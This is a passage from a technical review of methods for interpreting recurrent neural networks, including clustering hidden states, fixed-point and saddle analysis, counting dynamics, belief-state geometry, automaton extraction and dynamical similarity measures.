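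Tiňo and colleagues compared these machines with Markov models, which predict the next symbol from the most recent ones. With four symbols, a model that always uses the last five has 1,024 contexts, many of them rare. A variable-length Markov model adds an earlier symbol to a context only where this noticeably changes the prediction. Clustering the states of a contracting network has a similar effect. Where many histories share a long suffix, the states are dense, and k-means puts more centres there, so the clusters distinguish longer suffixes. But k-means does not use the next symbol, so some of these distinctions may not improve prediction.

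The score is the average of −log₄ P, where P is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. Both sequences used a four-symbol alphabet, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a uniform guess scores 1.

The first sequence came from a laser in a chaotic regime. The researchers sorted 10,000 changes in its activity into four symbols, for large and small rises and falls, and kept the last 2,000 for testing. The second sequence consisted of strings from a context-free language, in which every 1 has a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, in reverse order. In 1243, for example, the 4 matches the 2 and the 3 matches the 1. After the middle of a string, a model that stores the first half can predict the remaining symbols with certainty. Before that, no model can predict where the middle will be. From this Tiňo and colleagues calculated that the best possible score was 0.477.

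The network scores are averages over ten runs:

| Model | Laser | Context-free language |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Trained network, own output | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Clusters of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Best possible | not known | 0.477 |

On the laser series, the clusters of a random network predicted slightly better than the Markov model, and training improved the score by only 0.03. Tiňo and colleagues used the training settings that had worked best, so poor settings do not explain the small gain. On the context-free language, training closed almost four fifths of the gap between the untrained network's score and the best possible score. The trained network's clusters also reached their score with as few as 20 centres, whereas the untrained network benefited much more from having many centres.

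Kolen argued that clusters offer no useful insight into how a network processes its task. The laser result shows that the clusters of an untrained network can still carry a lot of information about what comes next, because sequences with the same recent symbols often continue in the same way. The two positions are compatible because the information in a cluster need not come from training. An observer can predict the laser from the clusters of a trained network, but most of that success does not come from training the recurrent weights. Training them accounts for a much larger share of the success on the context-free language.

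### How input frequencies move the clusters

Clustering algorithms respond to how many states lie in each region, and that depends on how often each input sequence occurs. Suppose network A receives + with probability p at every step, independently of the other steps. The average state is then 2p − 1. After a + the average is (2p + 1)/3, and after a − it is (2p − 3)/3. K-means gives:

| Probability of + | Centres for k = 2 | Centres for k = 3 |
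|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.67 and 0.67 | −0.67, 0.44 and 0.89, or the mirror image |
| 0.9 | −0.40 and 0.93 | −0.40, 0.53 and 0.98 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 and 0.40 | −0.98, −0.53 and 0.40 |

Every row has the same update map and the same attractor under zero input. Changing how often + and − occur moves only the centres when there are two clusters, but changes the groups themselves when there are three. When + is common, k-means places its extra centre on the positive side, and the automaton we would extract tracks whether there have been no, one or at least two +'s since the last −. When − is common, the automaton counts −'s instead. Both automata are deterministic, so checking for conflicting transitions would not reveal that the difference comes from the sample.

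Density-based methods have a related problem with rare sequences. With p = 0.9, only about 10 of 1,000 states follow two −'s in a row. DBSCAN with a radius of 0.1 and a minimum of 20 neighbours would label them as noise, although the network processes this ending in the same way as any other.

The order of the symbols also affects the clusters. If + and − strictly alternate, network A settles into two states, 1/2 and −1/2, which form two sharp clusters. If we shuffle the same symbols, the states spread over all four ranges in the earlier table. Sharp clusters may therefore simply result from very regular input.

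### Hidden states that follow the data source

Training to predict a sequence gives the hidden states another reason to follow the statistics of the input. Suppose the data come from a hidden Markov model, a source with a few internal states that emits a symbol whenever it moves from one state to the next. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to keep track of the probability of each internal state. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief. If T_x is the matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting x and moving from one state to another, the update is

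new belief = (old belief × T_x) / (sum of the entries of old belief × T_x).

Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same predictions for everything that follows, so a good predictor's hidden states may plausibly be arranged in the same way as the beliefs. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported this arrangement in transformers, which process a whole text at once instead of carrying a hidden state from step to step.

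Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested this by training tanh networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers on four sources. The recurrent networks had four layers of 64 units and learned to predict the next symbol in sequences of eight. One source, Mess3, has three internal states and three symbols, a, b and c. If the states are equally likely at the start, the belief over them is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after an a, (0.975, 0.013, 0.013) after a second a, and (0.59, 0.36, 0.05) after b and then a. Recent symbols have the most influence here too, but the source's matrices determine how far apart the beliefs for different endings lie.

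Riechers and colleagues then looked for a single affine map, a matrix plus a constant offset, that turns the activity of all layers into the correct belief. For Mess3, the map must fit up to 9,840 histories from 256 numbers each, so the regression cannot just memorize the answers. The fit was good in all four architectures, but the same procedure gave a poor fit for networks with random weights. For the Bloch Walk source, the error of an LSTM and a transformer fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs of training.

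The comparison with random weights is a well-chosen control. Mess3 has infinitely many beliefs, which form a fractal, but the states of a random contracting network can also form a fractal. A picture of the trained states alone would therefore not have ruled out the suffix effect. The comparison shows that training changed how the states are arranged.

Riechers and colleagues also tested a description based only on the last three symbols, which the networks matched much less well than the beliefs. This comparison is less conclusive. For Bloch Walk, the three-symbol description needs a separate coordinate for each of its 64 contexts, while the beliefs lie in a plane, so the regression had a much harder target. The comparison also doesn't show how well a description with longer suffixes would do.

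Hidden states can match the beliefs without forming clusters and without the network having several attractors. A network that tracks the infinitely many beliefs of Mess3 has no natural number of clusters. The regression also picks out the directions in which the activity reflects the belief, whereas k-means uses distances in all directions, including those unrelated to it. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports that networks with purely linear updates can predict such sources almost optimally and recover the probabilities of their internal states. Under a frozen input, a linear network cannot have two separate attracting fixed points. Hidden states can therefore hold well-organized predictive information without an attractor for each prediction.

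A network can also predict well without this arrangement. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* mentions a model with hand-picked weights that solves one of the paper's tasks perfectly, even though no affine map recovers the beliefs from the model.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with two baselines, the same network before training and a variable-length Markov model. For clustering, the first baseline involves running the untrained network on the same inputs, clustering its states with the same algorithm and number of clusters, and computing the same score. Only the difference between the trained and untrained scores is evidence of learning. A single random network may be unusual, so it is best to repeat the comparison with several sets of initial weights.

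The ambiguity score of Muškardin and colleagues would suit this comparison. Their more accurate networks had clearer clusters on regular languages, which suggests that training contributes to the match. Scoring each network before training as well would show how much it contributes. Training should improve the score only a little for automata whose state depends only on the last few symbols, and much more for automata like the parity machine.

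The untrained network must have the same initialization as the trained one, because the initialization determines how long a suffix of the input the hidden state reflects. *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) tested untrained LSTMs and GRUs with 50 units by starting them from a state of all ones and feeding them only zeros for 20 steps. With PyTorch's default weights and no offsets, the state quickly decayed to zero. The paper attributes this to gates that start near 0.5 and so roughly halve the old content at each step.

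*Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies* (2026) gives an offset of 1 as the convention for the LSTM's forget gate, which controls how much of the old memory remains. The gate then starts at about 0.73, while the corresponding gate in the GRU conventionally starts at 0.5. If nothing else acted on the memory, it would fall to 1% in about 7 steps in the GRU and about 15 in the LSTM. An untrained LSTM with this offset may therefore distinguish suffixes about twice as long as an untrained GRU does, a difference unrelated to the task.

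With large enough random weights, the suffix argument no longer applies. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the weight scale at which this happens for LSTMs and GRUs. The criterion is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a small displacement grows per step. It is negative for small weights and becomes positive above a critical scale, which depends on the spread of the random offsets. A direct test for a particular network and input is to start two copies in different states, feed both the same symbols and measure how quickly they converge.

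These studies measured how fast states decay or separate and did not cluster them. They indicate when suffix clusters are possible in an untrained gated network, but not how clear the clusters would be.

A strong contraction can also leave too little information to cluster. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a pretrained language model that carries a state from token to token and lets it decay gradually. After 128 tokens, the final state was nearly the same for all sentences, and a classifier trained on it always chose the most common class. The paper attributes this to accumulated contraction. Contraction can explain the loss of early words, but the bound does not make states equal when the latest inputs differ. Either the last tokens had little effect on the state, or the sentences ended with the same tokens, as they would if the researchers had added padding to reach a fixed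 length.

Some of the preference for recent input survives training. Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs* that, for networks with linear updates, training from random weights is equivalent to training a network that weights past inputs directly and favours the recent ones. The strength of the preference depends on the variance of the initial recurrent weights. The proof relies on an approximation for very wide networks and does not cover tanh or gated units, but it gives a reason to expect suffix clusters in trained networks even when the task does not require them.

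### Changing the input distribution

The other control keeps the trained weights and changes the input sequences. A researcher can make rare symbols more common, shuffle the order, or sample every short suffix equally often, then cluster the new states with the same settings. Clusters that move, split or disappear depend on the input sample as well as the network.

In network A, raising the frequency of + from 50% to 90% moves both k-means centres by 0.27. In the one-unit parity network, the two centres stay in place whatever the frequency of ones, because the network's two maps differ only in sign and the state settles near 0.96 or −0.96.

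In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) report clusters of hidden states that depended on the input. They trained networks of 150 ReLU units to turn random Gaussian input into sequences with the statistics of a hidden Markov model. While the input continued, the hidden states moved around closed orbits and gathered in regions that matched the different outputs. Without input, every trajectory went to a single fixed point, and they found no sign of a separate attractor for each region.

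Torre and colleagues also varied the variance of the input between 0.1 and 4, and the orbits grew with it. They describe the radius as growing linearly with the variance, but their published update, h(t) = ReLU(W h(t−1) + U x(t)), implies that it grows with the standard deviation. The update has no bias terms, and ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so doubling every input eventually doubles every state. Raising the variance from 1 to 4 should therefore double the radius. In either case, the positions of the clusters depend on the scale of the input, and the clusters vanish when the input is zero.

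The new sequences should be ones on which the network still performs its task. If accuracy drops, the clusters may have changed because the network is failing, and that change would give little evidence about the clusters it uses when it works.

Clusters can be stable even when the network remembers only the latest input. In a network with the update h′ = tanh(h/3 + 10s), the input is so strong that the state is always very close to 1 or −1. The cluster centres stay in the same place under any input distribution, but which cluster the state falls into depends only on the last symbol. We can detect this by comparing histories with the same ending. In this network, strings that share their last ten symbols all fall into one cluster, while in the parity network they can fall into either, depending on the earlier symbols.

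## When clusters reflect transients and slow movement

Researchers usually record hidden states at equal time steps, so a trajectory leaves more recorded states where it moves slowly. If the state moves at speed v and the time step is Δt, consecutive recorded states are vΔt apart, so their density along the path is 1/(vΔt). A clustering algorithm that responds to density will produce a cluster wherever v is small, even if the region contains no attractor.

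### A slow passage without a fixed point

The simplest example has one variable:

dx/dt = r + x².

When r is positive, x always increases and there is no fixed point. The speed is lowest at x = 0, where it equals r, and this slow point is a ghost like the one in Sussillo and Barak's two-variable system. The solution is

x(t) = √r tan(√r t).

The tangent goes from −∞ to ∞ as its argument goes from −π/2 to π/2, so the whole passage takes time π/√r. The part between −c and c takes (2/√r) arctan(c/√r).

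With r = 0.01, the passage takes about 31 time units, and x spends half of that time within 0.1 of zero. If we record x every 0.1 time units as it moves from −1 to 1, we get 294 states, 53% of which lie in the middle tenth of the path. DBSCAN with a radius of 0.02 and a minimum of 10 neighbours would group the states from about −0.17 to 0.17 into one cluster and label the rest as noise.

A network could not keep a value in this cluster indefinitely, because every trajectory leaves it even if the input does not change. All trajectories take the same time to pass through, and a state's position shows how far through the cluster its trajectory has moved, so a network could use the cluster as a timer.

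### Waiting near a saddle

A trajectory can also slow down near a saddle. There, a displacement along the unstable direction grows as e^(σt), where σ is the positive eigenvalue in continuous time. If the displacement is δ₀ when the state arrives and the state has left once it reaches D, the dwell time is

T = ln(D/δ₀)/σ.

In discrete time, the number of steps is ln(D/δ₀)/ln λ, where λ is the eigenvalue above 1.

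For the saddle in Sussillo and Barak's other two-variable system, σ is about 0.37. With D = 0.1, a state that arrives with a displacement δ₀ of 0.001 stays for about 13 time units. Each tenfold reduction in δ₀ adds 6.3 units, so a state would have to arrive with a displacement of about 10⁻⁶ to stay for 31 units, as long as the passage past the ghost.

Long stays near a saddle are therefore rare unless something steers the states towards it. If the states' initial displacements are spread evenly between 0 and D, the average stay is 1/σ, or 2.7 units here, and the share of states still there after time t is e^(−σt). A large cluster around a saddle suggests that the same inputs repeatedly send the state close to the boundary between two basins. Dwell times also distinguish a saddle from a ghost, because they vary widely near a saddle and hardly at all near a ghost.

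### Cutting a line into clusters

In the sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, slow movement does store information, but clustering misrepresents how. They trained four architectures on three collections of reviews and analyzed the best network for each combination. When they removed the input from the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the state nearly stopped within a few steps, close to the line of nearly fixed points that stores the balance of praise and complaint.

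An average Yelp review has about 175 words. In this LSTM, displacements along the line decay most slowly, with a time constant of about 1,000 words. The next two slowest have time constants of about 100 words, and the rest decay faster. The search accepted points where the mean squared change per unit was below 10⁻⁸, so a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step. At that speed, it would drift by less than 0.02 over an average review.

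Suppose the visited states are spread evenly along a line of length L. K-means with k clusters cuts the line into k equal pieces, and the mean squared distance to the nearest centre is L²/(12k²). Doubling k always divides this error by four, so no number of clusters stands out. The average silhouette score is about 0.63 for two pieces and stays above 0.5 for any larger number, which can look like evidence of separate groups even though there are no gaps between them.

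Actual reviews do not spread the states evenly along the line. The IMDB collection, for example, contains highly polarized reviews, so the final states are likely to gather towards the two ends. Two clusters there would reflect how the reviews were selected rather than two attractors.

An automaton built from these clusters can also fail to reproduce the network's computation. Suppose the line runs from −1 to 1, we cut it into ten clusters of length 0.2, and each favourable word moves the state by 0.05. Only a quarter of the states in a cluster cross into the next one. If we keep only the most frequent transition for each cluster and word, the automaton stays in the same cluster on every favourable word, so it never adds them up. With 40 clusters, each favourable word moves the automaton by one cluster, but weaker words still have no effect.

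The line attractor only partly explains these networks. The linear models around the nearly fixed points have an error of about 10% for a single step. These errors accumulate over a whole review, and the linearized LSTM classifies much less accurately than the original. One of the twelve networks, a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp, also had an unstable oscillation.

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, extended the analysis to more than two classes. They began with an artificial language that has one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. The correct label for a phrase is the class whose evidence word appears most often. When they trained a GRU on three classes, its hidden states filled an approximately equilateral triangle, and two dimensions accounted for more than 97% of the variance. Each evidence word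 moved the state towards the corner for its class, while the neutral word barely moved it.

The triangle is two-dimensional because only the differences between the counts matter. Adding one evidence word for every class changes all the counts but not the answer. Aitken and colleagues likewise found N − 1 dimensions for N separate classes. Networks trained on three classes of news articles also had a roughly triangular surface of slow points, though it was less symmetrical. Only two directions, both within the surface, kept information for about the length of an average document. Most others lost it within a few words.

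K-means with three clusters could split such a triangle into its three corners and match the labels well, but it would put some phrases with nearly equal evidence in different clusters. The number of labels doesn't reliably predict the geometry either. For ratings from one to five stars, the networks again had only two slow directions, because neighbouring ratings share much of their vocabulary. Strong regularization during training can reduce the number of dimensions further.

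### Counting with transients

A network can also store information in its distance from a fixed point that it never reaches. Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe this in *Representation Beyond Finite States* for aⁿbⁿ, the context-free language of n a's followed by n b's. The network reads one string after another and predicts the next symbol. It cannot predict when the first b will come, but after that it can predict the remaining b's and the a that starts the next string.

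Their example has two recurrent logistic units. The map for a has an attracting fixed point at (0.44, 0.03), with eigenvalues of −0.775 and −0.395. The map for b has a fixed point at (0.05, 0.41), with eigenvalues of −0.349 and −1.36. Wiles and colleagues call this point a repeller, but it is a saddle, since it attracts along one direction. The network counts as follows:

1. While it reads a's, the state approaches the attractor. After n a's, its distance is roughly d₀ × 0.775ⁿ, where d₀ is the initial distance.
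2. The first b sends the state close to the saddle. The remaining distance becomes a displacement along the saddle's unstable direction.
3. Each further b multiplies this displacement by about −1.36.
4. When the displacement is large enough, the state crosses the output boundary and the network predicts an a.

After n a's and n b's, the size of the displacement is about d₀ × (0.775 × 1.36)ⁿ, up to a constant factor. If the product in brackets were exactly 1, the displacement would return to the same size for every n, and a fixed boundary could detect the end of the string. The formula for the dwell time near a saddle gives the same result, because each extra a reduces δ₀ by a constant factor and so lengthens the dwell time by a constant number of b's.

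The actual product is about 1.05, so the match is not perfect. The negative eigenvalues make this error less harmful because they send the state to alternate sides of the fixed point, and the output boundary lies on only one side. The state can therefore cross the boundary only at every other b, and its displacement grows by a factor of 1.36², or 1.85, over those two steps. Since 1.05ⁿ takes about 12 steps to grow by that factor, the linear model can count correctly for about 12 consecutive values of n. Without the alternation, it would count correctly for about six. This may be why, as Wiles and colleagues report, networks with alternating states usually generalize better than those that stay on one side.

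The count has no upper limit, so with finitely many clusters, the states for two different counts, say 5 and 8, must fall in the same cluster. After five b's, the network has to predict an a if it started from the count-5 state, but another b if it started from the count-8 state. The two states are therefore not equivalent, even though they share a cluster.

A distance-based algorithm makes this mistake early because the states for large counts lie close together. After 20 a's, the distance from the attractor is only 0.6% of its initial value. The states form a cluster around a real attractor, but the network uses the small differences between them. Feeding the network more a's would confirm that the attractor exists but would not reveal the count. To find the count, a researcher has to start the network from several states in the cluster, feed it the same series of b's each time and compare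 the outputs. Counting of this kind would also help explain why Muškardin and colleagues found so few clear clusters in networks trained on context-free languages, although they did not examine the mechanism in their test.

Noise limits how far the network can count. If the distance starts at 1,000 times the noise level, it falls to the noise level after about 27 a's. This agrees with Casey's corollary about networks with noisy states.

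Longer strings provide part of the evidence that trained networks learn to count in this way rather than memorize a separate state for each length. After training on n from 1 to 11, many networks also predicted the strings for 12 and 13 correctly, and one reached 18, though these are modest extensions. Gradient training was unstable because counting to high numbers requires eigenvalues just on either side of −1, where a small change in the weights can turn an attracting point into a repelling one. With a search that kept a weight change only if it improved the predictions, a network jumped from n = 42 to n = 49. Describing this network as a finite automaton would take about 100 states, while the dynamical description needs only the two fixed points and their four eigenvectors.

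The mechanism also extends to aⁿbⁿcⁿ, a language that no pushdown automaton can recognize. While the network reads b's, it counts down along one direction and up along another, to prepare for the c's. In one trained network with two recurrent units, the matching eigenvalues had magnitudes of 0.725 and 1.42 for the a's and b's, and 0.762 and 1.34 for the b's and c's, so the product of each pair is close to 1.

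### Memory in a cycle or along a slow manifold

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, studied tasks in which a network must wait before responding. In the simplest version, the network starts from a given state, outputs 0 during a delay and then briefly outputs 1. They trained 100-unit networks with rank-2 recurrent weights, which reduced the dynamics to two variables they could plot.

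In some of the networks, the state moved slowly along a line of slow points until the delay ended. In others, the state followed a cycle, and the network responded when the state reached a certain part of it. Both kinds of network produced a sequence of active units during the trial, so clustering the states recorded then might not distinguish them. After the trial, the networks with slow points settled into persistent activity, while those with a cycle repeated the sequence.

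Training can turn one mechanism into the other. In a network with a delay of 150 milliseconds, a line of slow points formed early, later curved and finally became a cycle. Kurtkaya and colleagues explain the preference for cycles at long delays with two small models, each with one trainable number r. The first is the equation dx/dt = r + x², started at x = 0, which takes a time π/(2√r) to reach infinity. For this time to equal T, r must be π²/(4T²). The second is a cycle with frequency r that responds after half a turn, so a response at time T requires r = 1/(2T).

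In both models, too large a training step can move r into a range where the error no longer changes with r and learning stops. The largest safe learning rate falls with the delay T as T⁻⁴ or T⁻⁵ for the slow passage, depending on the length of the response, but only as T⁻² or T⁻³ for the cycle. Doubling the delay divides this limit by 16 or 32 for the slow passage and by 4 or 8 for the cycle.

Kurtkaya and colleagues then trained more than 35,000 networks without the restriction on rank. Most had to remember which of two cues had appeared and respond on the matching output after a delay. Slow points appeared mainly at short delays and cycles at longer ones. When the task also required the output to return to zero after the response, the successful networks used cycles, even though they still had to remember the same cue for the same length of time.

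The number of networks makes the trend convincing, but the labels are rough. Kurtkaya and colleagues kept the networks running after the response and measured how much the firing rates varied over a period as long as the trial. They labeled a successful network a cycle if the standard deviation was at least 0.1 and a slow point otherwise. A network that stored each cue in an ordinary stable fixed point would therefore also be labeled a slow point, and a slowly fading oscillation could be labeled a cycle. The plots of the two-variable networks are better evidence for the mechanisms.

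A decaying oscillation can also hold a memory. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes networks that had to compare two signals separated by a gap, and that stored a property of the first signal, such as its frequency, in the amplitude of a decaying oscillation. Because the state keeps cycling, a cluster of nearby states would reflect the oscillation's phase as well as the amplitude that carries the memory.

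### Attractors and the transitions between them

Even when a network stores its memories in separate attractors, the transients between them matter because the network changes its memory through them. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) models attractors and transitions together as a directed graph. The nodes are the stable fixed points under zero input. An arrow runs from one node to another if a push of limited size can carry the state from the first into the basin of the second. The arrow's excitability threshold is the size of the smallest push that does this.

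For example, a two-unit network can store two bits if each unit follows h′ = tanh(3h + 6u), where the input u is usually 0 and occasionally 1 or −1. Without input, each unit has attractors close to 1 and −1, with basins that meet at 0, so the network has four attractors near the corners of a square. From (1, 1), flipping one bit takes a displacement of about 1, and flipping both takes about √2. An input of −1 to one unit changes its 3h + 6u from about 3 to about −3, which flips that bit in a single step.

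For a trained network, Ceni and colleagues search for fixed points starting from visited states, as Sussillo and Barak did. They then record how each input pulse displaces the state near an attractor and find the few directions that contain most of these displacements. Within those directions, they lay a grid of points around the attractor, run the network from each point without input and note where it ends up. The distance from the attractor to the nearest grid point that leads to another attractor estimates how far an input must push the state to make the network switch attractors.

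They applied this to 500-unit networks trained on the two-bit task. In one accurate network, the fixed points lay in a plane, and the state spent most of its time near that plane. But the state left the plane to switch between memories, and the switches needed three dimensions. A researcher who kept only the two directions with the most variance before clustering would therefore miss part of how the network switches.

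Clustering can also turn parts of these transitions into separate groups. With four attractors and four possible pulses, a pulse that arrives when the network has settled sends it to one of at most 16 places. A pulse arrived at about 10% of the time steps, so in a record of 10,000 states, each place would receive about 60 states. That is enough for DBSCAN to report a cluster if the states lie close together, even though the network may move on at the next step. These states belong to the graph's arrows rather than its nodes.

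The graph can also explain errors. One network had a low average error but occasionally gave the wrong output. The search found the four attractors the network needed and two unwanted ones. Around time step 13,200, the state entered one of the unwanted attractors, where the output was (−0.84, −0.40) instead of (−1, −1). The average error would not have revealed this cause, and a clustering algorithm limited to four groups could easily have merged this attractor with its neighbour.

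Ceni and colleagues also compared two networks with the same training error. The network with unwanted arrows and uneven routes out of its attractors broke down at a noise level of 0.08, while the one with neither broke down at 0.14. This fits their explanation, but two networks are too few to establish a general rule. The method also covers only stable fixed points and brief pulses, and its grid of starting states grows exponentially with the number of directions. With 12 points per direction, three directions need 1,728 starting states and ten need about 62 billion.

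### Telling slow passage from storage

Speed, longer delays and eigenvalues help to distinguish slow passage from storage. Each should refer to the input under which the network has to keep its memory. In discrete time, they typically look like this:

| Structure | Speed while the input stays constant | State after a much longer delay | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracting fixed point | falls towards zero | stays | all magnitudes below 1 |
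| Line of nearly fixed points | falls, then stays very low | has drifted along the line | one close to 1, the rest smaller |
| Ghost | falls, then rises again | has left after a similar time in every run | one close to 1, the rest smaller |
| Saddle | falls, then rises again | has left after a time that varies between runs | at least one magnitude above 1 |
| Cycle | does not settle at zero | keeps returning to the same states | often a complex pair with magnitude above 1 at a fixed point inside the cycle |

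Speed has to be measured for long enough to distinguish a ghost from an attractor, because the state slows down during the first half of its passage past a ghost just as it would on the way to an attractor. Lengthening the delay separates the two cases. If the state has settled on an attractor, each trial keeps adding records to the cluster until the delay ends, but if it is only passing through, the number of records per trial stops growing once the state has left.

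The eigenvalues identify a saddle but may not distinguish a ghost from a line of nearly fixed points, since both have an eigenvalue near 1. The two differ in how far the state moves during the task. In the example with r = 0.01, a state at the ghost moves by only about 0.05 in 5 time units, so a network could use the region as a memory for that long. After 15 units, the state has moved by about 1.4 and the memory is lost. Aitken and colleagues accordingly treat a point as fixed if it stays nearly in place for about as long as an average phrase.

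## What each method leaves out

Clustering groups only the states the network visited, and it uses their positions but not their movement. A fixed-point search can find states the network never visits and shows how nearby states move, but it covers one constant input at a time and gives little information about behavior far from the points it finds.

### States that the inputs never reach

Most saddles do not appear as clusters, because few states stay near them. In the 3-bit flip-flop, a saddle marked how far a pulse had to push the state to change a memory, but the states recorded between pulses would mostly form eight clusters, one for each memory. Recorded states also almost never lie exactly on the border between two basins.

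A researcher can find the border between two basins of attraction by bisection, starting with two visited states that go to different attractors under the same frozen input. The researcher runs the network from the point halfway between them, then keeps the half of the segment whose ends still go to different attractors. Twenty repetitions shorten the segment by a factor of about a million. A trajectory that starts on the shortened segment stays close to the border for a while, and if it slows down near a saddle, its slowest state is a good starting point for minimizing q.

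Clustering can also miss whole attractors. Suppose a network reads random zeros and ones and enters a separate attractor only after 20 ones in a row. That takes about two million steps on average, so a record of 10,000 states would very probably include none from that attractor.

The same thing can happen when a network runs longer than it did in training. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained sets of 400 networks on three tasks that involve timing or memory. In interval reproduction, for example, a network receives two pulses and must produce a third after the same interval. After training, they let each network run without input until its state entered a cycle or nearly stopped changing, and they summarized its behavior as a small graph. They counted networks with the same graph as one type of solution.

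They then tested whether activity during the training trials predicts the type. They measured features such as the speed and curvature of the trajectories and gave them to a classifier. Its score, Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Task | Most common types | Share of the 400 networks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the sizes of two pulses | 8 | 69% | 0.46 |
| Compare two intervals | 4 | 88% | 0.45 |
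| Reproduce an interval (GRU) | 5 | 87% | 0.61 |

Activity on the training trials gives some indication of what happens later, but it doesn't reliably identify the type. A classifier with other features might do better. Running the network past the end of the trial is an easy way to find out the type, but the result matters only if the network will run that long in practice.

### Searching for counterexamples

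For networks that accept or reject strings, an algorithm can look for the strings that a sample lacks. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* builds on L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which string it fails.

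The trained network can answer the first kind of question by classifying the string. To answer the other kind, Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a coarse partition of the hidden states:

1. Put all hidden states in one region.
2. Starting from the initial state, follow the network and the automaton through the same strings, and note which automaton state goes with which region.
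3. If the network and the automaton classify a string differently, return it as a counterexample.
4. If one region goes with two automaton states, take an ending that the automaton accepts from one of them and rejects from the other. Add this ending to the strings that led to the region, and run the results through the network.
5. If the network disagrees with the automaton on any of these longer strings, return that string. Otherwise, split the region and start again from step 2.

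In a parity network, for example, the strings 0 and 1 at first lead to the same region. If the automaton already separates them and the network agrees, the region is too coarse and the algorithm splits it. The network and the automaton differ on every counterexample, so a poor partition cannot add unnecessary states to the automaton.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to accept strings of letters and brackets only if the brackets were balanced. A GRU and an LSTM correctly classified all of the training strings, about 44,600 with brackets nested up to 11 deep. Within 400 seconds, the method extracted automata that handled nesting up to depth 8. When L* tested its proposals on random strings instead, it reached only depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM. Clustering the training states by k-means, with up to 100 clusters, gave automata that were nearly right up to depth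 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings. The search for counterexamples also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepts.

An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. Each of these took less than four seconds to find. K-means produced an automaton that rejected every string.

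The method did not explain this LSTM either. After about three minutes it proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and it made no further progress in the time allowed. Even when the automaton and the partition agree, the automaton may not match the network. With a limit of 30 seconds each, the method recovered the intended language for 36 of 54 networks trained on small random languages. It is a good way to find behavior outside the sample, but it produces a useful automaton only if a small one exists. The strings it finds can also provide new hidden states for clustering and starting points for a fixed-point search.

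### Direction and speed

Clustering ignores the order in which the network visited the states. If a state moves around a circle of 12 equally spaced points, it visits each point equally often whether each step is 30° forward, 30° back or 150° forward, so the clusters are the same. Counting transitions between clusters recovers only part of the difference. With one cluster for each half of the circle, the state changes clusters on one step in six whether it moves forward or back by 30°, so the counts don't show its direction.

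Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) to compare how states move. For each network, the method joins the current state to several earlier ones in one long vector and fits a matrix A that predicts the next such vector. A linear model of enough past states can approximate a nonlinear system over a wide range, unlike a linearization around a single point. The distance between two networks is then

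d = min |A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹|,

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The minimum runs over all rotations and reflections C, so it does not matter how the states are oriented.

For the points on the circle, we can skip the earlier states and let A be the rotation itself. The distance between steps of 30° and −30° is zero because they are mirror images. The distance between steps of 30° and 150° is about 2.45.

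Even the direction and speed of every visited state may not be enough. The following three one-unit systems all start from h(0) = 0 and all produce exactly h(t) = 1 − 0.9^t, because their inputs compensate for their different dynamics:

| Update | Input u(t) | A displacement of 0.1 after 20 more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 h(t−1) + u(t) | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| h(t−1) + u(t) | 0.1 × 0.9^(t−1) | 0.1 |
| 1.1 h(t−1) + u(t) | 0.2 × 0.9^(t−1) − 0.1 | 0.67 |

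No analysis of the undisturbed states alone can tell these systems apart. If the update rule is known, fixed-point analysis can distinguish them by their eigenvalues, which are 0.9, 1 and 1.1. Without the rule, a researcher needs to know the input or see how the system responds to disturbances.

Ostrow and colleagues ran a similar test on three noisy two-dimensional systems: one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable fixed point. They optimized the inputs to the last two so that their average trajectories matched those of the first. They then simulated 200 noisy trajectories for each of 100 networks of each kind. DSA distinguished the three kinds, but a comparison of the average states could not. DSA could do so because the noise kept displacing the states, and the single trials showed how the states moved afterward.

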